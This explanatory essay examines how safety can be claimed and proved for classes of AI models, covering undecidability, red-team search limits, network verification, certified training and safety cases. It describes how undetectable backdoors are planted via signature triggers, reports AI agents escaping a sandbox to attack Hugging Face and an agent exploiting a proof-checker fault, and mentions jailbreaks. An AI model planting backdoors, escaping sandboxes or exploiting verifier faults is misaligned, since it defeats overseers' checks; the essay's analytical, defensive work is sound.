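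Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the same article that inability arguments would "fail over the next year". For biology, this was close to what happened at Anthropic. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help.

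One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, was roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, explains that the company had decided to prepare reports meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had reached the threshold. This is sensible when a model may be near the threshold, because treating it as above adds some work, while wrongly treating it as below could be much worse.

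The argument in the new report is mainly about the model's goals and Anthropic's safeguards, though parts of it still depend on what the model cannot do. Its premises include that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, and that earlier models showed no warning signs during wide use. Anthropic warns that arguments from earlier models cannot establish in advance that all its future models will be safe. Such an argument needs a well-observed earlier model that resembles the new one and is not dramatically less capable.

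Chan describes a general shift from claiming that "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to claiming that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. Developers would have to test the monitoring as well as the model, for example by having experts play an AI that is trying to get round its safeguards. Chan said "not at all" when Transformer asked whether the field was ready to rely on such tests.

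A developer can at least attempt this for a model on its own servers, but it doesn't work for every model below a threshold, because many of them run on computers that no developer monitors. The case for the safety of these models depends almost entirely on their being unable to cause serious harm, and models can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

Inability arguments still work for models that are weak enough. Suppose skilled people fine-tuned the 400 versions and gave them good tools, and none could complete even the first step of any known route into the practice network. Those test results would give the regulator a strong reason to think that none could carry out a whole attack. The base model's $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might be a reason for her to test a larger model first.

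## What no general procedure can decide

Tests, comparisons and thresholds all leave some models or inputs unexamined. The regulator would prefer a program that could read the code of any AI system and always report correctly whether the system is safe. A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no such program can exist. Some AI systems can still be proved safe, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean that none can.

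### The logical form of the claim

Take the claim that no input ever makes program $P$ break into a network. Let $V(P,x,s)$ mean that $P$, given input $x$, has broken into a network by step $s$. Anyone can check this for a particular $x$ and $s$ by running the program for $s$ steps and looking at what it did. (If the program makes random choices, the random numbers count as part of the input.) The claim that $P$ is safe is

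$$\forall x\, \forall s\; \neg V(P,x,s),$$

where $\forall$ means "for every" and $\neg$ means "not". Its denial is $\exists x\, \exists s\; V(P,x,s)$, where $\exists$ means "there is".

Logicians call the safety claim a $\Pi_1$ ("pi-one") statement, which means that everything passes a check that always finishes. Its denial is a $\Sigma_1$ ("sigma-one") statement, which means that at least one thing passes such a check. One example, called a *witness*, is enough to establish a $\Sigma_1$ statement, but establishing a $\Pi_1$ statement takes a proof that covers every case.

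Kang and Kim illustrate the difference with two events of 2026. (Their paper is a November 2026 preprint that they say rests on known results.) The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had found a way out of their sandbox, and so a witness to the statement that one existed. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many with computer-checkable proofs. Each correct proof is a witness to the statement that some theorem has a proof. A mathematician who fails to find a proof loses only time and computing power, but a company that fails to find a way out of its sandbox will probably keep relying on it.

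The company's original claim was about 400 versions, so it adds "for every $P$ in the class $C$":

$$\forall P\, \forall x\, \forall s\; \big(P \notin C \ \text{ or } \ \neg V(P,x,s)\big).$$

If people can check whether a model belongs to $C$, for example by comparing its hash with the company's list, they can check everything inside the brackets. The three "for every"s then merge into one. Programs and inputs are files, and a file is a long number, so the single number $2^P 3^x 5^s$ can encode the program, the input and the number of steps. A claim about every model in a class therefore has the same form as a claim about one model, and a single combination of model, input and number of steps can refute it. Kang and Kim don't apply the merging rule to classes of models, but this result follows directly from the rule.

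The logical form of a safety claim can change if people can't check whether a model belongs to the class. Suppose the company claims that every version that always refuses hacking requests in English also refuses them in French. If a tester gets one version to help with a hacking request in French, she still has to show that this version always refuses in English. That is itself a claim about every input, so she may have found a counterexample and be unable to prove it.

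### Why a perfect safety checker cannot exist

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no procedure gets this right for every program. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

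A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. Kang and Kim give the argument for escapes from a sandbox, and it works the same way for break-ins:

1. Pick any program $E$, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Take a program $Q$ that breaks into a network on some input.
3. Write a new program that first simulates $E$, and starts $Q$ only if the simulation stops.
4. If $E$ stops, the new program goes on to break in, so it is unsafe. If $E$ runs forever, the new program never reaches $Q$, so it is safe.
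5. Give the new program to the safety checker. The answer reveals whether $E$ stops, and no procedure can reveal that for every $E$.

For example, $E$ might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. To classify the combined program correctly, the checker would have to settle the question.

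The argument holds only if at least one unsafe program exists. Simulating $E$ must also neither cause a break-in nor prevent the one that $Q$ causes afterwards. This second condition fails if the company's service cuts off every program after an hour, because $Q$ may never run.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is never outputting a recipe for a nerve agent. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being less than a million characters long, which a computer can check by counting. Kang and Kim use the halting argument instead of Rice's theorem because a program can escape while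 it is running, whatever it finally outputs.

### A better search is still only a search

Testers increasingly use one AI model to think of attacks on another. However good the attacking model is, a failed search does not prove that no attack exists.

Suppose the outside firm trains an attack generator on every jailbreak ever published and allows it a million attempts per program. The firm reports "unsafe" as soon as an attack works, and "no violation found" if it reaches the limit. Kang and Kim prove that an "unsafe" report is always right, but that the firm will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

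If the firm made only finitely many of these mistakes, someone could list them all in a table and check each program against it before running the search. The table and the search together would be a perfect safety checker, which can't exist. This proof requires the generator to be a computer program that always produces another attempt, but the quality of the attempts doesn't matter. Kang and Kim call this "proposer independence". The result holds for both a generator that tries inputs in alphabetical order and the best attacker anyone will ever train.

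The firm could remove the limit. If its generator eventually tries everything, it will find every violation that exists, but it will run forever on a safe program. Someone watching it couldn't tell a safe program from one whose first violation is still to come.

A better generator is still useful because it finds more failures for the same money. The theorem also leaves open how many of the infinitely many mistakes involve programs that anyone would build. Perhaps most involve contrived ones, like the program that searches for an even number. So if a strong attacker searches for failures and finds none, that can be good statistical evidence. It becomes a proof only if the search is known to have gone far enough.

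### One procedure for all programs, or one proof for one program

Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly sorts *all* programs into safe and unsafe. For any one program, however, either "always answer safe" or "always answer unsafe" is a correct procedure, and a proof could establish which. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints "no" is safe, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that. A proof could also cover a restricted class, such as every program that sends its output through a particular filter.

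Proof has a limit too. Kang and Kim point out that some safe programs have no safety proof in a given mathematical theory. Suppose $E$ searches for a contradiction in the theory and stops if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, $E$ never stops and the combined program is safe. But proving this within the theory would also prove the theory's own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic. A developer has little reason to build such a program, however.

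*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing for the much stronger conclusion that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and that powerful enough models will be unpredictable. Turing's theorem alone can't establish this, because it only rules out a procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it halts. The behaviour of a particular program may still be decidable.

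*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint from June, concludes that only narrow AI, which no longer changes what it computes, can have a lasting certificate of safety. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Rice's theorem but reaches a more useful conclusion, as did their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Since nobody can sort arbitrary systems into safe and unsafe, the 2025 paper recommends that developers build systems from parts they have proved safe, and combine the parts only in ways that preserve safety. Developers can build an unlimited number of provably safe systems this way.

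Melo and colleagues' simplest example is a filter. A "judge" program checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless stock reply. Every output the system gives therefore satisfies the judge, no matter how the model inside works. The model does have to finish its calculation, or the judge has no output to check. They warn that putting a model in a loop, as agents do, can break this guarantee, and they suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. They add that stopping makes the question of whether a system is aligned decidable, but doesn't make the system aligned.

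The hardest part is writing the judge. To filter out help with break-ins, it would have to recognise that help however it was disguised. Even then, an agent could still do harm through a series of outputs that each look innocent.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting systems to finite machines that halt does not remove the difficulty. One finite system can be checked in principle, but a general system may need a guarantee that holds across all finite hardware configurations. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary logical statement, whether it is true in every finite structure. This is correct, but it again rules out only a single procedure that works for all statements. A developer has to prove just one statement, and may be able to. For example, the argument that nothing gets past the filter without the judge's approval is the same for a small computer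 as for a large one.

The preprint's other main argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no procedure can always tell whether a system's next change will preserve its safety status. The preprint then infers that no procedure can tell whether a system *already known to be safe* will stay safe.

This doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change deletes every output except the one for input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "no" is always right. The original question is undecidable because it requires finding out whether the program was safe to begin with. A system could also keep learning new skills forever while sending every output through the same filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that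 the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a fixed set of changes, but argues that such a system gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

### Finite networks and the cost of checking them

A trained neural network performs a fixed, finite calculation. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and the software around it normally stops it after a set number of tokens. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability. As with Dijkstra's multiplier, someone could in principle try every possible input, but there are far too many.

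In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that deciding whether any input in a given range produces an output in a forbidden range is *NP-complete*. A fast method that worked for every such network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

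The question is hard because a network can contain a logic puzzle. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and suppose the puzzle requires "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The expression

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

equals 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it isn't, and one ReLU unit can compute the maximum. If the network adds up $k$ such expressions, one for each requirement, its output reaches $k$ only when an input solves the whole puzzle. Anyone who can say whether the output ever reaches $k$ can say whether the puzzle has a solution.

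Checking a safety claim is coNP-complete because the claim is that the forbidden output never occurs. Such a claim resembles a $\Pi_1$ statement on a finite scale. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known type of short proof works for every safe network.

This result concerns the worst case, and not every network is hard to check. Katz and colleagues' solver proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. But a large language model has millions of units, and nobody has a method that works reliably at that size.

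### Which theorems in *The Alignment Trap* hold up

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a far more sweeping argument, with five "pillars of impossibility" that are supposed to put safe, highly capable AI out of reach. One of its theorems, that checking a model for perfect safety is coNP-complete, is sound as a worst-case result.

Yao then extends the theorem to models that may occasionally fail, and says it covers the one-in-a-billion failure rates that society would demand of powerful systems. But the proof covers only permitted failure rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of bits in the input. There are $2^m$ possible inputs, so a limit below $2^{-m}$ doesn't allow even one of them to fail. Once inputs reach 30 bits, which is less than four characters, $2^{-m}$ is smaller than one in a billion and the theorem no longer covers that rate. For a looser limit, such as the company's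 1 in 1,000, random trials can support the claim however long the inputs are.

According to another theorem, robustly safe models take up zero volume among all possible settings of a network's weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof does not account for models that are safe with some margin. If a model is comfortably within the safety limit, a tiny change to its weights leaves it within the limit, so it is surrounded by a small region of safe models that has volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple models (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume should have produced none.

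The other theorems are a mixed group:

| Claim | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| For any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and is still unsafe | Yes | A model can fail on an input that the tests leave out |
| If models with no failures have zero volume, so do models with a small failure rate | No | The proof treats the larger set as if it were inside the smaller one |
| A hidden fault can survive any alignment method that preserves capability, and stay hard to detect | Not as argued | The fault appears on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it about once in 1,000 times |
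| For any list of alignment methods, some model defeats them all | No | One method could replace every model with one that always refuses |
| Training paths almost never reach a perfectly safe model | Only if safe models are extremely rare | The proof assumes this |

The sound results give the regulator good reason to distrust anyone who offers a fast and perfect checker for all networks, but not to reject a proof about a particular network or a test of a claim that allows some failures.

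### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make a more careful argument about hidden faults in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A *backdoor* is a fault that someone plants in a model and can set off with a secret trigger. They consider a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans.

In one construction, the supplier adds a check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. If an input contains a valid signature, the classifier reverses its answer. The supplier can sign an input by changing it slightly, but nobody else can forge a signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers therefore has practically no chance of telling this classifier from one without the check, whatever inputs she picks. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most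 cryptographers believe. Someone who can read the network's weights might still notice the check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a person who has the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the normal training method but secretly picks the "random" numbers it uses. The result covers a simple kind of model built on random features, and it relies on a stronger assumption, that a certain problem related to modern cryptography is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, under a different assumption. Neither result covers large language models or suggests that honest training produces such backdoors by accident.

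Even so, they matter for a company that buys its base model from a supplier it doesn't trust. For these kinds of model, an honestly trained network and a backdoored one can be indistinguishable by any feasible test, so a checker that sees only the finished network must pass both or reject both. The company would do better to control how the supplier makes the model, for example by choosing the random numbers itself and checking that the supplier used them.

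## Proving a property for every model in a restricted set

No procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but a short proof can cover infinitely many models if they are similar enough. Take a network with a single neuron, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose both inputs are 1, the first weight can be any number from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second can be any number from −0.6 to −0.4. The lowest and highest possible outputs are

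$$0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7.$$

All of these models therefore output between 0.3 and 0.7. If only an output above 1 is harmful, they are all safe, and two sums were enough to prove it. A set like this, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit, is called a *box*. An auditor can check whether a model belongs to the box by comparing its weights with the limits.

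If the inputs also vary, each between 0.9 and 1.1, the first product lies between 0.81 and 1.21 and the second between −0.66 and −0.36. The output therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.85 for every model in the box and every input in the range.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In a larger network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. *Interval bound propagation* applies the calculation above to each layer in turn, using the ranges from one layer to work out the ranges for the next. This takes only about four times as much computation as running the network once.

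Interval propagation can give ranges that are far too wide because it tracks each number's range but not how the numbers are related. Suppose two neurons output $u$ and $v$, each between 0.3 and 0.7. The next layer computes $u+v$, which lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and $u-v$, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The layer after that recovers $u$ by adding these two numbers and halving the result, and recovers $v$ by subtracting the second from the first and halving the result. But interval propagation treats the sum and the difference as if they could vary independently, so it gives $u$ and $v$ each a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which is twice as wide as the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the network still outputs $u$ and $v$, but the calculated ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

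This example is contrived to be bad and leaves out the ReLU steps, but *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also reports that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

A range that is too wide can't make an unsafe set look safe, so the method is *sound*, meaning that it certifies a property only if the property is true. But it isn't *complete*, because it may fail to certify a safe set. If the range is too wide to be useful, an evaluator can divide the box into smaller boxes and check each one, but halving the ranges of just 20 weights produces more than a million boxes.

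She can also use *linear bounds*, which limit each neuron's output by sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. These keep some information about how the numbers are related, so they are usually tighter but take longer to compute.

### Networks with random weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw from it produces a different ordinary network. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) compute a lower bound on the probability that a drawn network is safe, meaning that it gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. They draw a set of weights, put a box around it, and use interval or linear bounds to check whether every network in the box is safe. After thousands of draws, they merge safe boxes that overlap and add up their probabilities. The total is the lower bound.

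One test of this method used a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. For four safety properties, the guaranteed probability was between 0.970 and 0.9999. Interval bounds took between 26 and 136 seconds. Linear bounds took about five times as long and gave slightly better results.

They also certified networks with more than a million parameters that recognise handwritten digits. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the guaranteed probability was above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. The guarantee covered only changes of at most 0.001 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

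A guarantee of 0.97 leaves up to 3% of networks unproven, and these may be safe or unsafe. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) helps to separate the two cases by also collecting boxes in which every network is unsafe, which gives an upper bound on the probability of safety. A developer that needs a claim about every network it uses can discard any sampled network outside the safe boxes.

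This is harder for larger networks because each weight needs wider limits. Suppose a network has a million independent weights and the evaluator wants one box to contain 90% of the networks she might draw. Each weight must then stay within its limits with a probability of about 0.9999999. For a normal distribution, the limits must be more than five standard deviations either side of the mean, which loosens the bounds at every layer.

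### Keeping fine-tuned versions inside a box

The company in the example is more interested in versions it makes on purpose. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a trained model and look for a large box around its weights in which every model keeps a required level of accuracy on the original task. A developer can then fine-tune the model however it likes, as long as it moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit. If a weight's upper limit is 1.1 and training on a customer's data would raise the weight to 1.3, the developer sets it to 1.1.

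The guarantee then covers every version the developer will ever make in this way, whatever the new data or training method. But someone who has a copy of the weights can ignore the limits, so the guarantee doesn't help much with open-weight models.

The limits may also prevent the model from learning the new task. A smaller box may be more useful than the largest one, which may leave plenty of room for weights that hardly matter and none for those the new task needs. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on a new task averaged 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when the researchers used a little data from that task to choose which weights could move.

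Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image networks and on the last layer of a larger one, ResNet18. For text, they trained a single layer to detect hate speech or classify sentiment, using the lists of numbers that existing language models produce to represent a passage. The guarantees covered changes to that layer, not to the language models. They warn that in a deep network, loose bounds can leave the early layers practically frozen.

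The company could still use this approach for part of its service. If the monitor for suspicious conversations is a small layer on top of a fixed language model, the company could update the monitor every week and guarantee that its accuracy on known break-in attempts never falls below a stated level. The guarantee would not cover new kinds of attempt.

A box also reduces the amount of testing needed. For each test input, the bounds may show that no model in the box fails on it. If they show this for all of $n$ randomly drawn inputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on the share of inputs where *any* model in the box could fail. The same bound applies to each model's failure rate, so 10,000 inputs give a bound of 0.0003 for all of the infinitely many models in the box. Testing the 400 versions separately, with 10,000 clean trials each, gave a bound of 0.0009 for only those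 400 models. The company has to choose the box before anyone draws the inputs. Nobody yet knows how to compute useful bounds on whether a long conversation helps someone break into a network.

### Every model that corrupted data could produce

A developer may also worry that someone has tampered with its training data. *Certified training* puts limits on every model that could result if an attacker changed up to a stated number of examples.

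Sosnin and colleagues do this by calculating upper and lower bounds on the weights throughout training. Suppose a model has one weight, currently exactly 1, and trains on batches of 100 examples. Each example pulls the weight down with some strength, and each training step subtracts a tenth of the average pull from the weight. Every unaltered example has a pull of 1, but an attacker may have replaced one example in the batch, and the developer limits any example's pull to between −10 and 10. The average pull is then between 0.89 and 1.09, so the new weight is between 0.891 and 0.911, whatever the attacker did.

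At the next step, the calculation has to allow for another bad example and for every weight in that range, so the box keeps growing. Larger batches slow its growth. With 1,000 examples in a batch and still only one bad one, the first step would produce a range a tenth as wide. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often need larger batches or less training than usual. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does the worst possible thing to every weight at once, which no real set of bad examples could do.

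Their tests used small networks, and for the larger ones they bounded only the fine-tuning of the last layers. One network separated normal from abnormal retinal scans, and they fine-tuned it to recognise an additional condition. Once an attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car.

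In an older approach, the developer divides the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the models' most common answer. A changed example affects only one model. If 60 of 100 models give one answer and 40 give another, an attacker who changes nine examples can reduce the lead to 51 against 49, but can't reverse it. In one comparison, on handwritten digits with false labels, this approach never did worse than the method of Sosnin and colleagues and sometimes did better, although it needed 3,000 models.

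In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend certified training to cover the removal of training examples, for instance when people ask a company to delete their data. They also describe an exact version of the calculation, but it needs a copy of all the weights for every training step. For a model with a billion weights trained for 1,000 steps, that would be a trillion variables. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to present the first general method for ordinary training that is both sound and complete.

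*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies data splitting to models that write text. It calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a word, a phrase, or an agent's instruction to a tool. Splitting the data also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

In the work described here that bounds weights directly, the largest networks in which every weight could vary had just over a million parameters. The model gpt-oss-120b has about 100,000 times as many. The guarantees also concern properties like accuracy or the label a network gives an image, which are much easier to define than "substantial help with a cyberattack".

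### Making the surroundings safe

A developer can avoid analysing the model's weights by proving something about the system around it. The usual tool is an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Let $I(s)$ mean that the property holds when the system is in state $s$. According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof of this kind has to establish three things:

1. $I$ holds in every starting state.
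2. If $I$ holds in a state, it still holds after any single step the system can take.
3. No state in which $I$ holds is a violation.

Each of these concerns one state or one step, so a person can prove it by reading the code. Together they prove the property for runs of any length. The property holds at the start, so it holds after one step, then after two, and so on.

Suppose the company wants to prove that an AI agent never connects to a computer outside an approved list. When the agent starts, it has no connections. Only one part of the surrounding program can open a connection, and it checks the list first. This isn't a proof yet, because the agent might add an address to the list and then connect to it. To rule that out, the company needs a program in which no step can edit the list. It can then prove the stronger invariant that every connection is to an address on the list and the list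 hasn't changed.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it would hold for all 400 versions, for a later version, and for one that a criminal had trained to escape, as long as the surrounding program worked as described. Kang and Kim note that engineers have proved substantial software correct in this way, including a compiler and the core of an operating system.

An invariant is useful only if it rules out the harm people care about. The agents in the July 2026 incident could have attacked Hugging Face without violating the rule about approved addresses, because they were allowed to contact the package registry.

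### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system does to the outside world. They use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. Depending on the approach, this may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing.

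They argue for this approach by pointing to the weaknesses of testing. For example, OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. It doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For the care-home robot from McDermid and colleagues, the specification might be that its arm never touches anyone while the arm is moving. The arm moves at up to 0.5 metres a second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop. The engineers can't predict what a frail person will do, but they might assume that people there never move faster than 2 metres a second. A person and the arm then approach each other at no more than 2.5 metres a second, so they get at most half a metre closer while the arm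 is stopping. If the arm starts to stop whenever someone comes within half a metre, it meets the specification no matter which AI model controls it.

A robot that has to stop half a metre away from people can't help anyone out of bed. To do that, it must be allowed to touch people gently, and then the world model has to describe how much force a frail person can bear. A cautious world model has the same drawback as a loose interval bound, because the wider the range of possibilities it allows, the less anyone can prove about a useful system.

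Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we shouldn't expect strong guarantees of this kind about the physical world. A proof is about a mathematical model, and many of the most worrying threats involve things nobody can model well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, someone would have to know what it would do in a human body. The proof would also depend on accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and people would have to keep checking that the real system still matched the model.

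One reply is that engineers already build bridges and aircraft using imperfect models, with safety margins for what the models leave out. Another is that a verifier can use several world models and require the system to be safe in all of them. These replies are good where people understand the possible errors, as with the speed of a robot's arm, but much weaker for a new virus, because nobody knows how large a margin would be enough.

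An imperfect world model also limits what a proof can achieve. The total probability of harm satisfies

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm, if the world model is right}) + P(\text{the world model is wrong}).$$

If the proof reduces the first term to one in a million but the regulator thinks the world model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some important way, she can only conclude that the risk is below about 1%. Improving the proof would hardly change this, so she should ask for more work on the world model.

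The clearest progress since 2024 has been in finding proofs. Kang and Kim point out that finding a safety proof takes the same kind of search as proving a theorem. AI systems can now do this search at scale, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts show. Better search should make it easier to prove things about well-defined software, such as the program that opens an agent's connections. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection about modeling the human body, because mathematical theorems, such as those about prime numbers, don't require such a model.

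### The claim that AI without goals is safe

Some researchers hope to make a whole kind of AI safe by building it without goals. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for their own uncertainty. Later that year, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

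The argument for safety is roughly that a system with no goals has no reason to deceive people, resist being switched off or seek power. If this is right, it holds for every system built to the design, so it is a universal safety claim.

One objection is that people can turn such a system into an agent. A user could ask, "Which command is most likely to get me further into this network?", run the command, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat this thousands of times. The system would still only answer questions, but together with the program it would pursue a goal, and a version with good knowledge of the world might be very effective.

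So the claim also needs a condition on how the model is deployed, for example that the developer keeps the weights secret, limits what people can ask and doesn't connect the answers to tools. With that condition, the design could still be an improvement. Someone would have to build the agent deliberately, and a developer may find deliberate misuse easier to control than a model that develops its own goals during training.

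Deciding which systems belong to the class is also a problem. If a developer says that its system has no goals, an outsider needs a way to check this other than waiting to see whether the system does anything harmful. Otherwise, the claim that all systems without goals are safe is as empty as "all our properly aligned versions are safe". A developer can describe how it trained the system, but training sometimes has effects that nobody intended, as emergent misalignment shows.

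Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The limit must account for how many actions the agent will take, because small risks add up.

A second guardrail built from the same base model as the first may well miss the same actions, and so add very little.

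### What every proof assumes

Suppose the company proves that a system is safe and a computer program accepts the proof. Kang and Kim list four further conditions that must hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe.

A machine-checked safety proof assumes that the checker works. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts rely on Lean, a widely used proof checker. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault, found with the help of an OpenAI model, that could have let it accept invalid proofs. A later version fixed three more faults that OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to prove a contradiction in two different ways. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the fault to "prove" that all 400 versions were safe, or that none were. The regulator can reduce this risk by also running the proof through an independently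 written checker.

**The axioms are consistent.** If they contradict each other, a valid proof can establish something false. For claims of the form "no input ever causes a violation", consistency is enough to rule this out. Suppose the axioms proved such a claim and it were false. Some input would then cause a violation after a finite number of steps, and the axioms would be strong enough to prove that too, so they would be inconsistent. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions, because all proofs from the same axioms rely on it and mathematicians have studied the standard axioms for about a century.

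A safety proof assumes that its definition of harm is right. An agent proven to connect only to approved addresses could still do damage through one of them. No checker can detect this kind of mistake, so people have to read the definition and think about what it leaves out.

**The deployed system must match the one in the proof.** Kang and Kim point out that even a valid proof about OpenAI's sandbox as tested would not have kept the agents from escaping, because the deployed package registry could do more than the tested one.

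Small technical changes can also produce a model that the proof doesn't cover. For example, a company might round a model's weights to save money after someone has proved the model safe. A proof about a box can allow for this. If the box runs from 0.9 to 1.1 for a weight of 1.04, rounding that weight to 1.0 keeps it inside the box. Other changes, such as giving the model a web browser, need a new proof.

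## Assembling, reviewing and withdrawing the claim

Suppose the outside firm has finished its census. Each of the 400 versions went through 10,000 trials without a failure, and the company now has to explain in a safety case why this supports its claim. A safety case for a class needs four subclaims, which the company might fill in like this:

| Subclaim | The company's support | What could undermine it |
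|---|---|---|
| The class is fully described | A list of 400 hashes, and a service that refuses to run any file not on the list | An engineer can switch off the check |
| The property captures the harm | The firm's task bank and practice network | Customers want a kind of help that the bank leaves out |
| The evidence reaches every member | 10,000 clean trials on each version | Some versions recognise the practice network |
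| Nothing relevant has changed | Logs of every change to the service, and a six-month limit | Someone publishes a new jailbreak |

The subclaim about harm is easy to neglect because the written claim can be true without it. The written claim only limits failures on tasks from the firm's bank. If every task in the bank is about exploiting software bugs, a version could meet the limit and still write emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords.

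### How sure anyone can be of all four

Suppose the regulator is 95% sure of each subclaim. If her doubts are independent, the probability that all four are true is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

Her doubts may well be connected, but the union bound gives a minimum that holds in any case:

$$1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.80.$$

The highest possible figure is 95%, which applies if the subclaims can only fail together. If her doubts about the subclaims are independent, she would need to be about 98.7% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the whole argument.

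These percentages are degrees of belief, so she can't simply copy in the 95% from the firm's statistics, which assumes a perfect scorer and versions that don't recognise the test. Being 81% sure of the argument also doesn't mean there is a 19% chance that some version is unsafe, because the versions may all be safe even if the argument is flawed.

The company should work on its weakest subclaim first. If the regulator is 99% sure of three subclaims and 80% sure of the fourth, more work on the first three cannot make her more than 80% sure of all four.

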